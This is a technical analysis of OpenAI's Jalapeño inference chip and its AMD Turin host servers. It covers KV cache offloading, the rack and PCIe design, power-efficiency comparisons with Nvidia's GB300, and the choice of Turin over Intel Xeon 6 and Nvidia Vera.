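In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) measured how much time five types of agent spent on CPU work on two systems. The first had a 64-core Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the second had Nvidia's 72-core Grace processor and a faster H200 GPU. Searching a large collection of documents took 81 to 83 percent of the total time on the first system and up to 89 percent on the second. In a coding agent, running commands and Python programs took 25 to 38 percent on the first system and up to 65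 percent on the second.

The tools' share tends to grow with a faster GPU because the model's part shrinks. The two systems also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain the whole change. The study only used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which answer quickly and make the tools look relatively slow. Some of its authors work for Intel, which sells CPUs, but the basic finding is unsurprising because a faster accelerator can't speed up a database search on a CPU.

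These figures provide little evidence of how powerful Jalapeño's hosts need to be. Raj and colleagues ran the model and the tools on the same machine, but a data centre can run the tools on separate CPU servers connected over the network. It can then use a different processor in those servers and add more of them without changing the accelerator racks, so agents' demand for CPUs is not by itself a reason for a powerful host. OpenAI has not disclosed whether any tools run on the Turin hosts.

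Tools affect the host indirectly. While an agent waits for a program to finish, the model generates nothing for it, but the server still has to keep the conversation's KV cache somewhere. Keeping it in HBM leaves less room for active users.

### What the host's memory could be for

The server could move the waiting agent's cache to host memory, a technique called KV cache offloading. When HBM fills up, the serving program copies parts of the cache that it doesn't currently need to the host's DRAM. If the agent or user returns, the program copies them back so that the model does not have to repeat prefill. *Tiered Prefix Cache*, the documentation of a serving project, recommends always offloading to host memory and adding disks when that is not enough. It also notes that loading a cache from host memory is usually faster than recalculating it.

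DeepSeek R1, for example, needs about 70 kilobytes of KV cache per token in a 16-bit format. A 100,000-token conversation would need about 7 gigabytes, so a host with 1.5 terabytes of memory could hold about 210 such conversations if it used the memory for nothing else. Other models may need much more or less space per token.

In an article about its work with Moonshot, AMD calls offloading "mandatory" for agents because their caches no longer fit in HBM. AMD has an interest in selling the processors and accelerators involved, but independent tests support the need for more space. They also show that host memory is a poor replacement for HBM. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, Nvidia's H200 relied heavily on offloading to serve DeepSeek V4 Pro, and response times became unreasonable as the number of users grew.

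Offloading also needs good software. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's GPU software lacked a function for copying many pieces of data together, so the serving program had to copy them one at a time. This made offloading very inefficient until AMD added the function. OpenAI would need similar software for Jalapeño and has not published any results for it.

Offloading is closely related to prompt caching, which OpenAI already offers to developers. OpenAI says it stores the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later request starts in exactly the same way. Microsoft's *prompt caching*, a guide to the OpenAI models on its cloud, says the service can keep these caches for up to 24 hours by moving them to "GPU-local storage" when memory is full. That phrase could include host memory, but the online notes *kv cache* interpret it as solid-state drives in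 the same server. The Jalapeño hosts have both, so they could keep caches for recently used prompts in DRAM and older ones on the drives.

OpenAI could move inactive KV caches to the host even though it prefers to keep the cache "local" to Jalapeño, because that preference concerns the handover from prefill to decode.

Host memory can also hold model weights on their way from storage to the chips, which would make it quicker to restart a server or switch models. Tom's Hardware calculated that a model with a trillion parameters takes about half a terabyte in a four-bit format. If OpenAI splits the model across 32 chips, each of the four hosts needs to supply only a quarter of it, or 125 gigabytes. Several models would still leave most of each host's 1.5 terabytes free.

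OpenAI has not explained how it uses the memory. Caching seems the most likely reason to want so much, since weights need far less and the host's own programs should be small by comparison. Or OpenAI may simply have chosen a common server configuration to leave room for later needs.

The August tests do not help settle this, because their single-turn requests put little pressure on the cache. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* lists offloading, incremental tokenization, scheduling and routing among the overheads that such tests do not reveal. Routing matters because a returning user's request should go to a server that still has the relevant cache.

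In AgentX sessions, by contrast, the server can reuse more than 95 percent of the KV cache, according to Quilici and colleagues. A Turin host could be a bottleneck in such long conversations without visibly affecting Jalapeño's published scores.

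## How are the hosts joined to the chips, and what do they add?

How much a Turin host can help with long conversations also depends on how it is connected to its chips. Shan and colleagues describe the layout OpenAI designed with Celestica for Jalapeño systems, in which the host and chips sit in neighbouring racks connected by cables.

Each of the 16 host trays, code-named "Katsu", has two Turin processors with their memory, four solid-state drives and a 400-gigabit-per-second connection to the rest of the data centre. The accelerator rack holds 16 trays of Jalapeño chips, code-named "Vindaloo", and eight trays of network switches, code-named "Chana". Eight PCIe cables run across the front of the racks from each Katsu tray to its Vindaloo tray.

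The chips exchange data with each other through the Chana switches. Six switch trays connect the 128 chips within the rack, and the other two connect the rack to the rest of a 2,048-chip system. The PCIe cables therefore carry only traffic between the chips and their hosts. There are eight cables for eight chips, which suggests one cable per chip, and an even split would give each Turin processor four chips.

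| | One pair of trays | One rack pair | Largest system (16 rack pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño chips | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Turin CPUs | 2 | 32 | 512 |
| Host memory | 1.5 TB | 24 TB | 384 TB |
| HBM | 1.7 TiB | 27 TiB | 432 TiB |
| PCIe cables to the hosts | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |

The table uses 1.5 terabytes as the total for each host, which is the likelier reading. Memory makers usually count in binary units, so this probably means 1,536 gibibytes. That would give each chip 192 gibibytes of host memory in addition to its own 216.

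### Why give the hosts their own rack?

Space is one likely reason OpenAI put the hosts in an adjacent rack, though Shan and colleagues don't report its reasons. Fast signals travel only a short distance through copper, and Jalapeño's chips connect to their switches through a copper backplane with 8,192 pairs of wires per rack. Moving the hosts out lets OpenAI fit more chips within reach of the same switches. A single rack for both chips and hosts would have to hold 40 trays and supply about 160 kilowatts.

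Nvidia instead puts both kinds of processor in the same tray. According to Lenovo, which sells a version of Nvidia's GB300 rack, each of the 18 compute trays contains two CPUs and four GPUs. Nine more trays hold the switches.

Separate trays also make it easier to change the host. PCIe is a common standard, so OpenAI could connect a host with more memory or a newer processor without redesigning the accelerator tray. It would still have to test the new combination, and moving from x86 to Arm would require rebuilding the host software. But the flexibility is valuable for a first-generation chip, because its designers had to choose a host before they knew exactly how much work the host would do.

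The benefit for repairs is smaller. A technician can replace a memory module in a host without opening the accelerator tray, but the eight chips can't do much while their host is off. If OpenAI has split a model across 32 chips, losing one host could interrupt all 32. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI invested in tray-level redundancy but don't explain how it works. Fixed cables join the trays in each pair, so another host can't simply take over the chips. The redundancy may therefore consist of spare pairs.

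The cables are the most obvious drawback. Workers have to connect 128 of them for each rack pair, and each can come loose or fail at either end. Because the cables cross the front of the racks, a technician may have to unplug eight of them to remove one tray.

PCIe signals also weaken in long cables. A retimer, a small chip that receives a signal and sends out a clean copy, can extend their range. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would use Broadcom's PCIe products but had not specified which ones. Broadcom sells both retimers and PCIe switches, so it may supply parts of the connection between hosts and chips as well as the network between the chips.

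The distance itself should hardly slow the system. A signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre through copper, so a three-metre cable would add roughly 15 nanoseconds each way. An exchange over PCIe typically takes hundreds of nanoseconds even inside a server.

The cables probably use little extra power too. SemiAnalysis earlier estimated that linking two neighbouring Nvidia GB200 racks added 170 watts per switch tray. Those cables carried the much faster traffic between GPUs, so Jalapeño's PCIe cables should need considerably less.

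The second rack also takes up floor space. A Jalapeño rack pair holds 128 accelerators, or 64 per rack, while a GB300 rack holds 72. At the peak throughput OpenAI measured on DeepSeek R1, the pair would produce about 1.5 times as many tokens as one GB300 rack, but only three quarters as many per rack.

This is a reasonable trade for OpenAI, which can find floor space more easily than electricity. Shan and colleagues call the pair "basically a double-wide GB300 rack in terms of power draw", meaning that the two racks together draw roughly as much power as one GB300 rack.

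### How fast is the connection?

Jalapeño uses fifth-generation PCIe, which sends 32 gigabits per second over each lane. A 16-lane link can carry about 63 gigabytes per second in each direction. Lenovo gives 128 gigabytes per second for the same kind of link because it adds the two directions and ignores a small encoding overhead.

This report assumes that each Jalapeño cable has 16 PCIe lanes, which is common for accelerators. A server with two Turin processors offers up to 160 PCIe 5.0 lanes. Eight 16-lane links would use 128, leaving 32 for the two 200-gigabit network ports and the four drives. That is just enough if each port uses eight lanes and each drive uses four. If the cables have only eight lanes each, the PCIe speed in the next table halves and the transfer time doubles.

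| Route to one Jalapeño chip | Speed in one direction | Time to move 216 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| Its own HBM | 15,400 GB/s | 0.015 s |
| Other chips in the same rack | 600 GB/s | 0.4 s |
| Chips in other racks | 200 GB/s | 1.2 s |
| Its host, over 16 PCIe lanes | 63 GB/s | 3.7 s |
| An eighth of the host's network connection | 6.25 GB/s | 37 s |

Real transfers take longer than these theoretical minimum times. HBM is about 240 times as fast as the assumed PCIe link. Even the connection to a chip in another rack is about three times as fast as the connection to the nearby host.

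Host memory is therefore far too slow for data that a chip needs at every decode step. Jalapeño's fastest result on DeepSeek R1 was 1.43 milliseconds per token. In that time, a chip can read about 22 gigabytes from HBM but receive only 90 megabytes from its host. If OpenAI kept some of a model's weights in host memory and fetched them for each token, the chip would spend nearly all its time waiting.

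The link is fast enough for data that the chip needs only occasionally. The 7-gigabyte KV cache of a 100,000-token DeepSeek R1 conversation would take about 0.11 seconds to return over a single cable. That delay occurs once, when the user or agent comes back, so freeing space in HBM may be well worth it.

Loading a model is also quick if the weights are already in host memory. A trillion-parameter model of about 500 gigabytes, split across 32 chips, needs 15.6 gigabytes per chip, which the PCIe links could deliver in a quarter of a second. Fetching the weights over the data-centre network first would take at least 2.5 seconds, with each of the four hosts fetching its own share. Keeping popular models in host memory would therefore save more time than doubling the speed of the PCIe links.

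Ordinary requests use hardly any of the links' capacity. Even at Jalapeño's peak throughput on GPT-OSS, a host sends its eight chips only 1.7 megabytes of prompts per second, while the eight links together can carry about 500 gigabytes per second.

The Turin processors' memory should be fast enough for the links. With all twelve channels running at 6 billion transfers per second, each processor can read up to 576 gigabytes per second. Two processors together can supply more than twice what the eight links carry, though other work on the host also uses memory bandwidth.

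A host processor with a newer version of PCIe would not make the connection faster, because Jalapeño supports only the fifth generation. OpenAI therefore had little reason to choose a processor other than Turin for its link speed. That could change if a future Jalapeño has a faster interface.

### How much power do the hosts add?

The host rack draws about 31 kilowatts in production, according to Shan and colleagues, though the data centre has to reserve 50 for it. They put the accelerator rack, including its switches, at 130 kilowatts. The two racks together draw about 161 kilowatts, or about 1,260 watts for each of the 128 chips. OpenAI based its published efficiency figures on the 700-watt rating of the chip package alone.

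The hosts account for about 240 of the 1,260 watts. Each host draws 1.9 kilowatts, which is a lot for a two-processor server. The most powerful Turin models are rated at 500 watts each, and the rest would go to memory, drives, network cards, fans and power conversion. This suggests that OpenAI chose one of the more powerful models, but the figure isn't enough to identify which one.

The 130 kilowatts for the accelerator rack is probably a design limit, and a rack in normal use may well draw less. At 700 watts each, the chips would use about 90 kilowatts, leaving 40 for the switches, optical links and other equipment. But at 550 watts, their highest sustained draw in OpenAI's tests, they would use only 70 kilowatts, leaving 60 for the other equipment, which seems too much.

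Lenovo rates the GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, with a peak of up to 155. Another Lenovo page lists almost the same rated power, with liquid cooling removing 118 kilowatts of heat and air removing 18. These figures include the CPUs and switches. Dividing 135 kilowatts by 72 GPUs gives 1,875 watts per GPU, compared with the 1,400-watt package rating that OpenAI used.

Including the rest of the system raises Jalapeño's power per chip by 80 percent but the GB300's by only 34 percent. The added power is fairly similar, about 560 watts per Jalapeño and 475 per GB300, but the percentage increase is larger for Jalapeño because the chip itself uses less. Comparing package ratings alone therefore favours systems with many low-power chips, because it leaves out the power each chip needs for its share of the host and network.

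The table below applies the rack figures to the peak throughputs that OpenAI published. These are estimates, not results from OpenAI or SemiAnalysis, and they assume that the measured throughput per chip holds across a full rack.

| Basis of the comparison | Watts per chip, Jalapeño and GB300 | Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 | Lead on Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package ratings, as OpenAI published | 700 and 1,400 | 1.67× | 1.53× |
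| Racks, with the GB300 at its rated 135 kW | 1,260 and 1,875 | 1.24× | 1.14× |
| Racks, with the GB300 at its 155 kW peak | 1,260 and 2,150 | 1.43× | 1.31× |
| Racks, with Jalapeño chips at 550 W and the GB300 at 135 kW | 1,110 and 1,875 | 1.41× | 1.30× |
| Power reserved for the racks | 1,410 and 1,970 | 1.17× | 1.08× |

On DeepSeek R1, a Jalapeño rack pair would produce 1.48 times as many tokens as a GB300 rack while drawing 1.19 times as much power, which gives the 1.24-fold lead in tokens per unit of power. On GPT-OSS, OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the GB200, whose rack power SemiAnalysis estimated at 123.6 kilowatts. Jalapeño's lead there would fall from 1.9-fold to 1.5-fold.

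The 135-kilowatt figure is probably the fairest for the GB300, because it compares both racks near their rated power. The 155-kilowatt peak is less suitable for comparing energy use over time. NVIDIA explains that GPUs in a training cluster work in sync, so their power demand rises and falls together. These swings should be smaller in inference, because requests from many users arrive at different times.

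Using 550 watts for Jalapeño's chips is realistic but one-sided, because the Nvidia chips may also have drawn less than their ratings during the tests. Measuring both complete systems on the same workload would avoid this problem.

The last row of the table may matter most to an operator with a fixed power supply. If a data centre reserves 50 kilowatts for the hosts, it must be able to deliver 180 kilowatts to a Jalapeño rack pair. For the GB300, the row uses 142 kilowatts, the maximum in a design by the equipment maker Vertiv, as reported in ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform* (2025). At these power levels, Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 on Kimi K2.5 almost disappears.

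The hosts have 19 kilowatts more power reserved than they actually use, which may be partly because they are separate from the chips. In its GB200 analysis, SemiAnalysis pointed out that a system with x86 hosts could not shift power between the CPUs and GPUs as the work changed, so it needed a higher peak supply. The same probably applies to Jalapeño. OpenAI might be able to lower the reserve once it knows how much the hosts draw in regular service.

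### Comparing the power of the whole facility

SemiAnalysis measures power more broadly, counting everything a facility needs to run each system. Its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 1.87 kilowatts for the GB200 and 2.12 kilowatts for one GB300 GPU, including a share of the power for the host CPU, network cards and cooling. The GB300 figure is 13 percent higher than the 1.875 kilowatts from Lenovo's rack rating. Raising Jalapeño's power by 13 percent as well would leave the estimated leads unchanged.

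Jalapeño still leads in Shan and colleagues' comparison by facility power, and its lead was largest when serving each user at high speed. On Kimi K2.5, they report more than nine times the throughput of the next best chip at 100 tokens per second per user. If counting the power differently cut that lead by a quarter, it would still be almost sevenfold.

Their result for bulk work is harder to reconcile with the rack figures. On GPT-OSS, they found that Jalapeño reached nearly twice the GB200's highest throughput per megawatt. If the chart uses facility power for both systems, that implies about 1,100 watts per Jalapeño chip. Their rack figures give 1,260 watts per chip, not counting power for cooling the building.

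OpenAI estimates that, across whole systems, a GB300 uses about twice as much power per accelerator as Jalapeño. That gives a similar number for Jalapeño, 1,060 watts, which is half of SemiAnalysis' 2.12 kilowatts for the GB300. Lowering each chip's power from 700 to 550 watts in the rack calculation gives 1,110 watts, so both comparisons may have used Jalapeño's measured power and Nvidia's rated power. This is a guess, but it would explain why both show a larger lead for Jalapeño than the rack ratings do.

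The method of counting power does not affect OpenAI's speed results, because a request takes the same time either way. It does heavily affect the savings in bulk work, where a lead of about 1.1- to 1.4-fold over the GB300 seems more realistic than the published 1.5- to 1.7-fold.

The choice of host processor has a modest effect on these results because the hosts draw 19 percent of the rack pair's power. If another processor reduced the host rack's power by a fifth, the total would fall by about 4 percent, and Jalapeño's estimated lead on DeepSeek R1 would rise from 1.24 to 1.29 times. OpenAI could gain more from the B0 revision of Jalapeño, which is expected to improve performance per watt by 25 percent.

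## Why did OpenAI choose Turin?

A more efficient host would improve a Jalapeño system's efficiency by only a few percent, but an unreliable one could stop all eight chips attached to it. This fits the reasons IT之家 attributed to Ho: the processor was good enough, partners already knew it, and the plan was to limit risk and deploy quickly.

OpenAI was also content to buy the host processor ready-made, even though it wants more control over its hardware. When it announced Jalapeño in June, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "designing more of the stack ourselves".

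### Why a familiar host helps with a new chip

Bring-up is the work of getting newly made chips to run properly. Nearly everything around Jalapeño's host was new, including the chip, the accelerator tray and the software, which Shan and colleagues say the team started from scratch.

If a Jalapeño chip stops responding during a test, the fault could lie in its circuits, its software, a PCIe cable or the host. Engineers can check a Turin host by connecting a device they know works, such as an ordinary network card. They can also move the chip to another Turin server and see whether the fault moves with it. Engineers would learn less from these checks if the host processor were new too, because it could also have undiscovered faults.

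A reliable host was especially useful with the early A0 chips. Shan and colleagues report that these chips offered only limited tracing, so engineers had less detailed records of what the chips were doing. The work also soon involved several hosts. Within eight days, the team went from splitting a model across eight chips to splitting it across 32, which takes four host trays.

Each new part that a system needs adds to the risk of delay. As a hypothetical example, if four new parts each have an independent 80 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four will be ready is 41 percent. A fifth new part with the same odds lowers that to 33 percent.

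Choosing Turin still left some risk on the host side. OpenAI and Celestica had to test the Katsu tray, which was a new design, and the unusual arrangement of running eight PCIe cables from each host into the next rack.

IT之家 does not identify the partners who knew the platform. Celestica is an obvious candidate because it helped design the trays. The companies that will operate the machines also matter, because an operator that already runs EPYC servers has spare parts, monitoring tools and technicians who know how to repair them. Shan and colleagues mention neoclouds, which rent out AI computing, and report that OpenAI was trying to shorten the time between a rack's delivery and its first use.

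Many companies were in that position by 2025. At Turin's launch, AMD (2024) listed support from Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro, as well as all the major contract manufacturers and cloud providers. TechSpot noted that Turin uses the same SP5 socket as the previous EPYC generation. Manufacturers could therefore build on boards they already understood, although AMD warned that not every older system would accept the new processors.

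### Turin's specifications

AMD began selling Turin on 10 October 2024. The 27 models in the series have between eight and 192 cores, the units that run a program's instructions. Some models use AMD's standard Zen 5 core, and others use Zen 5c, a denser version that allows more cores per processor but has a lower top speed.

AMD (2025) explains in a white paper that each processor consists of several small chips. It has either up to 16 chips with eight Zen 5 cores each, for a maximum of 128 cores, or up to 12 chips with 16 Zen 5c cores each, for a maximum of 192. A separate central chip handles memory and PCIe, so the number of cores can change without affecting either. Every model has twelve memory channels, so OpenAI could pick a cheaper one without giving up memory bandwidth.

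OpenAI has not named its model. These are some of the possibilities, with AMD's launch prices for orders of 1,000:

| Model | Cores per processor | Cores per Jalapeño chip | Top speed | Rated power | List price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9965 | 192 | 48 | 3.7 GHz | 500 W | $14,813 |
| EPYC 9755 | 128 | 32 | 4.1 GHz | 500 W | $12,984 |
| EPYC 9575F | 64 | 16 | 5.0 GHz | 400 W | $11,791 |
| EPYC 9535 | 64 | 16 | 4.3 GHz | 300 W | $8,992 |
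| EPYC 9335 | 32 | 8 | 4.4 GHz | 210 W | $3,178 |

Even the smallest of these provides the eight cores per accelerator that Chung and colleagues' tests suggest is ample for GPU servers.

AMD sells the 9575F specifically as a host for GPUs. It estimates that the processor's high speed could help a cluster of 1,000 servers produce up to 700,000 more tokens per second, or about 700 per server. That speed matters less with Jalapeño's gigakernel, and tokenizing many long prompts at once benefits from more cores. The 9755 may suit Jalapeño better because it has twice as many cores as the 9575F and costs 10 percent more.

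OpenAI may be using a Turin processor that isn't in AMD's public price table. AMD's launch footnotes mention tests of one unlisted model, the 9V45.

### How well does Turin fit the host tray?

Several of AMD's two-processor test systems for the Turin launch had 1.5 terabytes of memory, in 24 modules of 64 gigabytes each. This makes it more likely that the reported 1.5 terabytes is the total for each Jalapeño host, and it suggests that OpenAI used a standard configuration instead of designing one for Jalapeño.

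The PCIe connections are a tighter fit. A single Turin processor has 128 PCIe 5.0 lanes. Adding a second does not double that number, because the two processors communicate over some of the same wiring. Each link between them takes 16 lanes from both. Server designers can choose three or four such links:

| Links between the processors | PCIe 5.0 lanes left in the server | Lanes left after eight 16-lane cables | Speed between processors, each way |
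|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 128 | 0 | 256 GB/s |
| Three | 160 | 32 | 192 GB/s |

If the cables have 16 lanes, the Katsu tray probably uses three links between its two processors, to leave enough lanes for its network ports and drives. This would slow traffic between the processors. Four Jalapeño chips could together receive about 250 gigabytes per second from their host, but only 192 if all the data came from the other processor's memory. Software can mostly avoid this by keeping each chip's data in the memory of the processor it connects to.

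If OpenAI used eight-lane cables, 64 lanes would be free even with four links between the processors. If the tray contains a PCIe switch, several devices could share the same lanes. Turin has enough connections in any of these cases.

### Which processors could OpenAI have used?

OpenAI's timeline at Hot Chips, as ServeTheHome recorded it, placed the architecture concept in late 2024 and the freeze of the circuit design in 2025. Turin went on sale at about the time of the concept and had been available for 13 months by tape-out. OpenAI would have wanted working host trays ready when the first chips came back from the factory in 2026, so it probably chose the processor during 2025. These were the main candidates:

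| Processor | Instruction set | Status during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Turin | x86 | On sale since October 2024 |
| Intel Xeon 6 | x86 | On sale since 2024 |
| Nvidia Grace | Arm | Shipping in Nvidia's GB200 systems |
| Nvidia Vera | Arm | Not yet shipping |

Systems with Vera were only starting to reach customers in August 2026, so a team that wanted to limit its risks in 2025 would have had good reason to avoid it. AMD's successor to Turin was not on sale either.

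The timeline therefore supports Ho's account, though less directly than his words might suggest. He described Vera as behind in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI had long been running Jalapeño with Turin. OpenAI's decision depended on what was available, or what suppliers had promised, a year or more earlier.

### Why not Intel's Xeon 6?

Intel is harder to rule out. TechSpot named Intel's Granite Rapids and Sierra Forest, both sold as Xeon 6, as Turin's main rivals at launch. Granite Rapids has larger, faster cores, and Sierra Forest has smaller, more efficient ones. Both were on the market before Turin.

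Ho's reported reasons apply to Intel almost as well as to AMD. AMD's share of the server processor market had reached 34 percent when Turin appeared, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AMD launches 5th Gen Epyc*, and Intel had most of the rest. OpenAI's partners had probably worked with Intel servers for even longer. Memory channels and PCIe lanes don't explain the choice either. Intel's largest Granite Rapids processors also have twelve memory channels, and two of them provide 192 PCIe lanes, more than two Turins do.

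Turin may have won on performance. AMD's launch footnotes compare published scores on SPECrate, a standard benchmark that runs many copies of ordinary programs at once:

| Two-processor server | Total cores | SPECrate score | Combined rated power of the CPUs | Score per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 384 | 3,000 | 1,000 W | 3.0 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 (Turin) | 256 | 2,720 | 1,000 W | 2.7 |
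| Intel Xeon 6780E (Sierra Forest) | 288 | 1,410 | 660 W | 2.1 |
| Intel Xeon 8592+ (previous generation) | 128 | 1,130 | 700 W | 1.6 |

The best Turin model does about 40 percent more work per watt than the Xeon 6780E, which would appeal to a company short of electricity. But AMD chose the comparisons, and it left out Granite Rapids, Intel's closest rival to the fastest Turin models. HotHardware's *AMD EPYC 9005 5th-Gen Turin Zen 5 CPUs Arrive* pointed out that AMD had gained customers through its higher core counts, but that Intel's two new processor families were changing this.

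The effect on a Jalapeño system's power use would be small in any case. If a host's Turin processors drew 1,000 watts and Intel processors drew 40 percent more for the same work, each host would draw an extra 400 watts with Intel. The 16 hosts in a rack pair would draw an extra 6.4 kilowatts, or 4 percent of the pair's total power.

AMD has also tested the two companies' processors as hosts. It reports in a marketing document that eight GPUs handled up to 20 percent more inference requests with two EPYC 9575F processors than with two Xeon 8592+ processors, and that training ran up to 15 percent faster. This test is more relevant than SPECrate because it measures the effect on the accelerators. However, the Intel processor was again from the generation before Xeon 6, and Jalapeño's software depends less on the host while it generates an answer. A similar test with Jalapeño might show almost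 no difference on short requests.

No public source explains why OpenAI didn't choose Xeon 6 or shows whether it seriously considered the processor. Roach's headline contrasts Turin only with Vera. Ho may have had a reason for preferring AMD to Intel that the reports left out, or Intel may not have come up in the interview.

Calling Turin a "pragmatic" choice implies only that it meets all of Jalapeño's needs, and several other processors might meet them too. Neither OpenAI nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published a test of Jalapeño with any other host, so there is no evidence that Turin is the fastest or most efficient choice.

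### Price, supply and existing ties with AMD

Price or supply could have decided the choice between two adequate x86 processors. List prices are a poor guide to what OpenAI paid, because large customers negotiate discounts. At list price, the 144-core Xeon 6780E cost $11,350, less than AMD's 128-core 9755 but more than several Turin models that would probably work as hosts. Every four Jalapeño chips need one host processor, so a processor shortage would leave finished accelerators idle.

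In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (August 2026), OpenAI includes AMD in a list of suppliers and argues that a credible choice among them helps to "maintain pricing discipline". The passage is about computing as a whole and does not mention host processors, but the same reasoning would favour buying hosts from a company other than Nvidia, whose GPUs Jalapeño partly replaces.

OpenAI also knew AMD before it designed the chip. At Turin's launch in October 2024, technical leaders from OpenAI and other companies discussed how they used AMD's software to run models on AMD GPUs, according to AMD (2024). In August 2026, Ho told Axios that OpenAI would need "a lot of compute" and named AMD as one source. AMD has a separate agreement to supply OpenAI with GPUs, which gives both companies a reason to cooperate on other products. This relationship may have made it easier for OpenAI's engineers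 to get early samples, technical help or a better price.

There is no documentary evidence that any of this caused the choice. Ho's explanation is credible on its own, because a tight schedule and an untested accelerator are good reasons to want an established x86 server, though weaker reasons to prefer AMD to Intel. The choice between those two may well have depended on unpublished terms.

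## Was Nvidia's Vera behind on maturity?

For standalone servers, the release dates support Ho's criticism of Vera. When Tom's Hardware published his remark in October 2026, Turin servers had been on sale for almost two years, while standalone Vera servers were only just reaching the market. But Nvidia had said in March that Vera was in full production, and it had delivered one of the first standalone systems to OpenAI in May.

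### What Vera is

Nvidia launched Vera, the successor to its Grace server processor, on 16 March 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It is meant mainly for running the tools that AI agents use and for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Both workloads can keep thousands of small programs running on CPUs at once.

Vera has 88 cores, which Nvidia designed itself and calls Olympus. Each core can run two tasks at a time. Vera's memory, a low-power type called LPDDR5X, delivers up to 1.2 terabytes per second, about twice what a Turin processor's memory delivers.

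Vera also connects directly to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink-C2C, which has a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. The link is coherent, meaning the hardware keeps data consistent when the CPU and GPU both use it. Nvidia describes it as seven times as fast as PCIe 6. That ratio is correct for a 16-lane PCIe 6 connection if 1.8 terabytes per second is the total for both directions, so the link should carry about 900 gigabytes per second each way.

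Turin comes in 27 models, but Vera comes in only one. Machine Herald's *NVIDIA Hand-Delivers First Vera CPUs to Anthropic, OpenAI, and SpaceXAI*, an AI-written news article, quotes Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, telling Tom's Hardware that there is only one Vera model. A customer who needs only 32 cores per processor can buy a small Turin but would have to pay for all 88 of Vera's.

### How a standalone Vera differs from one in a Vera Rubin system

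The processor is the same in both cases, but the machine around it is different. In a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, Nvidia combines Vera with its own Rubin GPUs, links and network chips. Nvidia can test that one combination thoroughly before any customer receives it.

Standalone Vera comes in servers with one or two processors, from makers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, or in a liquid-cooled rack of 256 processors. Nvidia rates the rack for more than 22,500 simultaneous environments, or one per core, where agents can run code separately. According to Nvidia's product page, the rack is a way to add CPU capacity alongside Vera Rubin systems, so it is meant for agents' tools.

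A Jalapeño host is a two-processor server that controls eight OpenAI chips over PCIe cables. The closest Nvidia product is a reference design from March in which Vera is the host for a board of eight Rubin GPUs. Server makers also pair such boards with x86 processors, so the connection is presumably PCIe. This design shows that Vera can be a host outside the NVL72 rack, but the accelerators in it are also Nvidia's. OpenAI and Celestica would still have had to design a Vera version of the Katsu tray and test it with Jalapeño.

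### What "maturity" could mean

Ho's published comments are brief. The headline of Roach's report quotes him saying standalone Vera is "a little bit behind… on that maturity level". The word "that" suggests he had just described Turin's maturity. IT之家's summary doesn't define maturity, and the closest it comes is mentioning the partners' experience with the AMD platform.

A processor can be mature in several ways, and Ho's reported words support some of them better than others:

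| Meaning of maturity | Support in Ho's words | Turin in early October 2026 | Standalone Vera in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' experience | Direct | Almost two years | Less than five months since the first deliveries |
| Time in production | Indirect | On sale since October 2024 | Chip in full production by March 2026 |
| Server designs on sale | Indirect | Wide choice from all major makers | Many announced, with sales due to start that autumn |
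| Repair experience | Indirect | Common parts, many machines in service | New type of memory module, few machines in service |
| Firmware and drivers | None | Two years of updates | No known public reports of serious faults |
| Ported software | None | OpenAI's host software already runs on it | OpenAI would have to rebuild and test its host software |

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a server and sets up its connections, and a driver is a program that lets the operating system control a device. Problems with either are common in new servers and would be especially troublesome for a host that has to detect eight new accelerators connected by long cables. Ho may well have had such problems in mind, but the published accounts don't confirm it.

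Immature software is a weaker explanation. Vera uses the Arm instruction set, but so does Grace, and Nvidia had shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace processors by May 2026. Operating systems and common AI programs had therefore run on Nvidia's Arm servers for years. OpenAI would still have had to adapt its own code, such as the Jalapeño driver and the host's part of its serving program, but switching from x86 to Arm would require that work however mature Vera was.

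### What the dates show

Nvidia's claim of "full production" and Ho's remark concern different stages, so they need not conflict. A chip is in full production when factories are making it in volume. Server makers then have to build it into machines, which customers have to install and test. When Nvidia announced in March that Vera was in full production, it promised systems from its partners only for the second half of the year. On 31 May, NVIDIA (2026) repeated the production claim and narrowed the date for those systems to "starting this fall".

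In between, Buck personally took the first standalone systems to OpenAI, Anthropic, Oracle and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA hand-delivers the first Vera CPU systems*. Machine Herald dates the visits to 17 and 20 May and calls 17 May a Friday, but it was a Sunday. The visits more likely took place on Friday 15 May and Monday 18 May. Channel Dive also reported that Nvidia had delivered the first batch by the middle of that week.

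In *Delivering Vera*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Finder said Vera was beginning to ship "at scale" with these deliveries. He runs Nvidia's data-centre CPU business, so he has an interest in describing them that way. A vice-president carrying machines to four customers is a publicity event and shows only that working systems existed.

The version with GPUs moved faster. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 22 July that NVL72 racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. In late August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the company's quarterly results that Vera Rubin was "now in full production".

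Standalone Vera became generally available on Oracle's cloud only in late October, Roach (2026) reported on the 28th in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*. That was more than seven months after Nvidia announced full production and almost four weeks after Ho's remark appeared.

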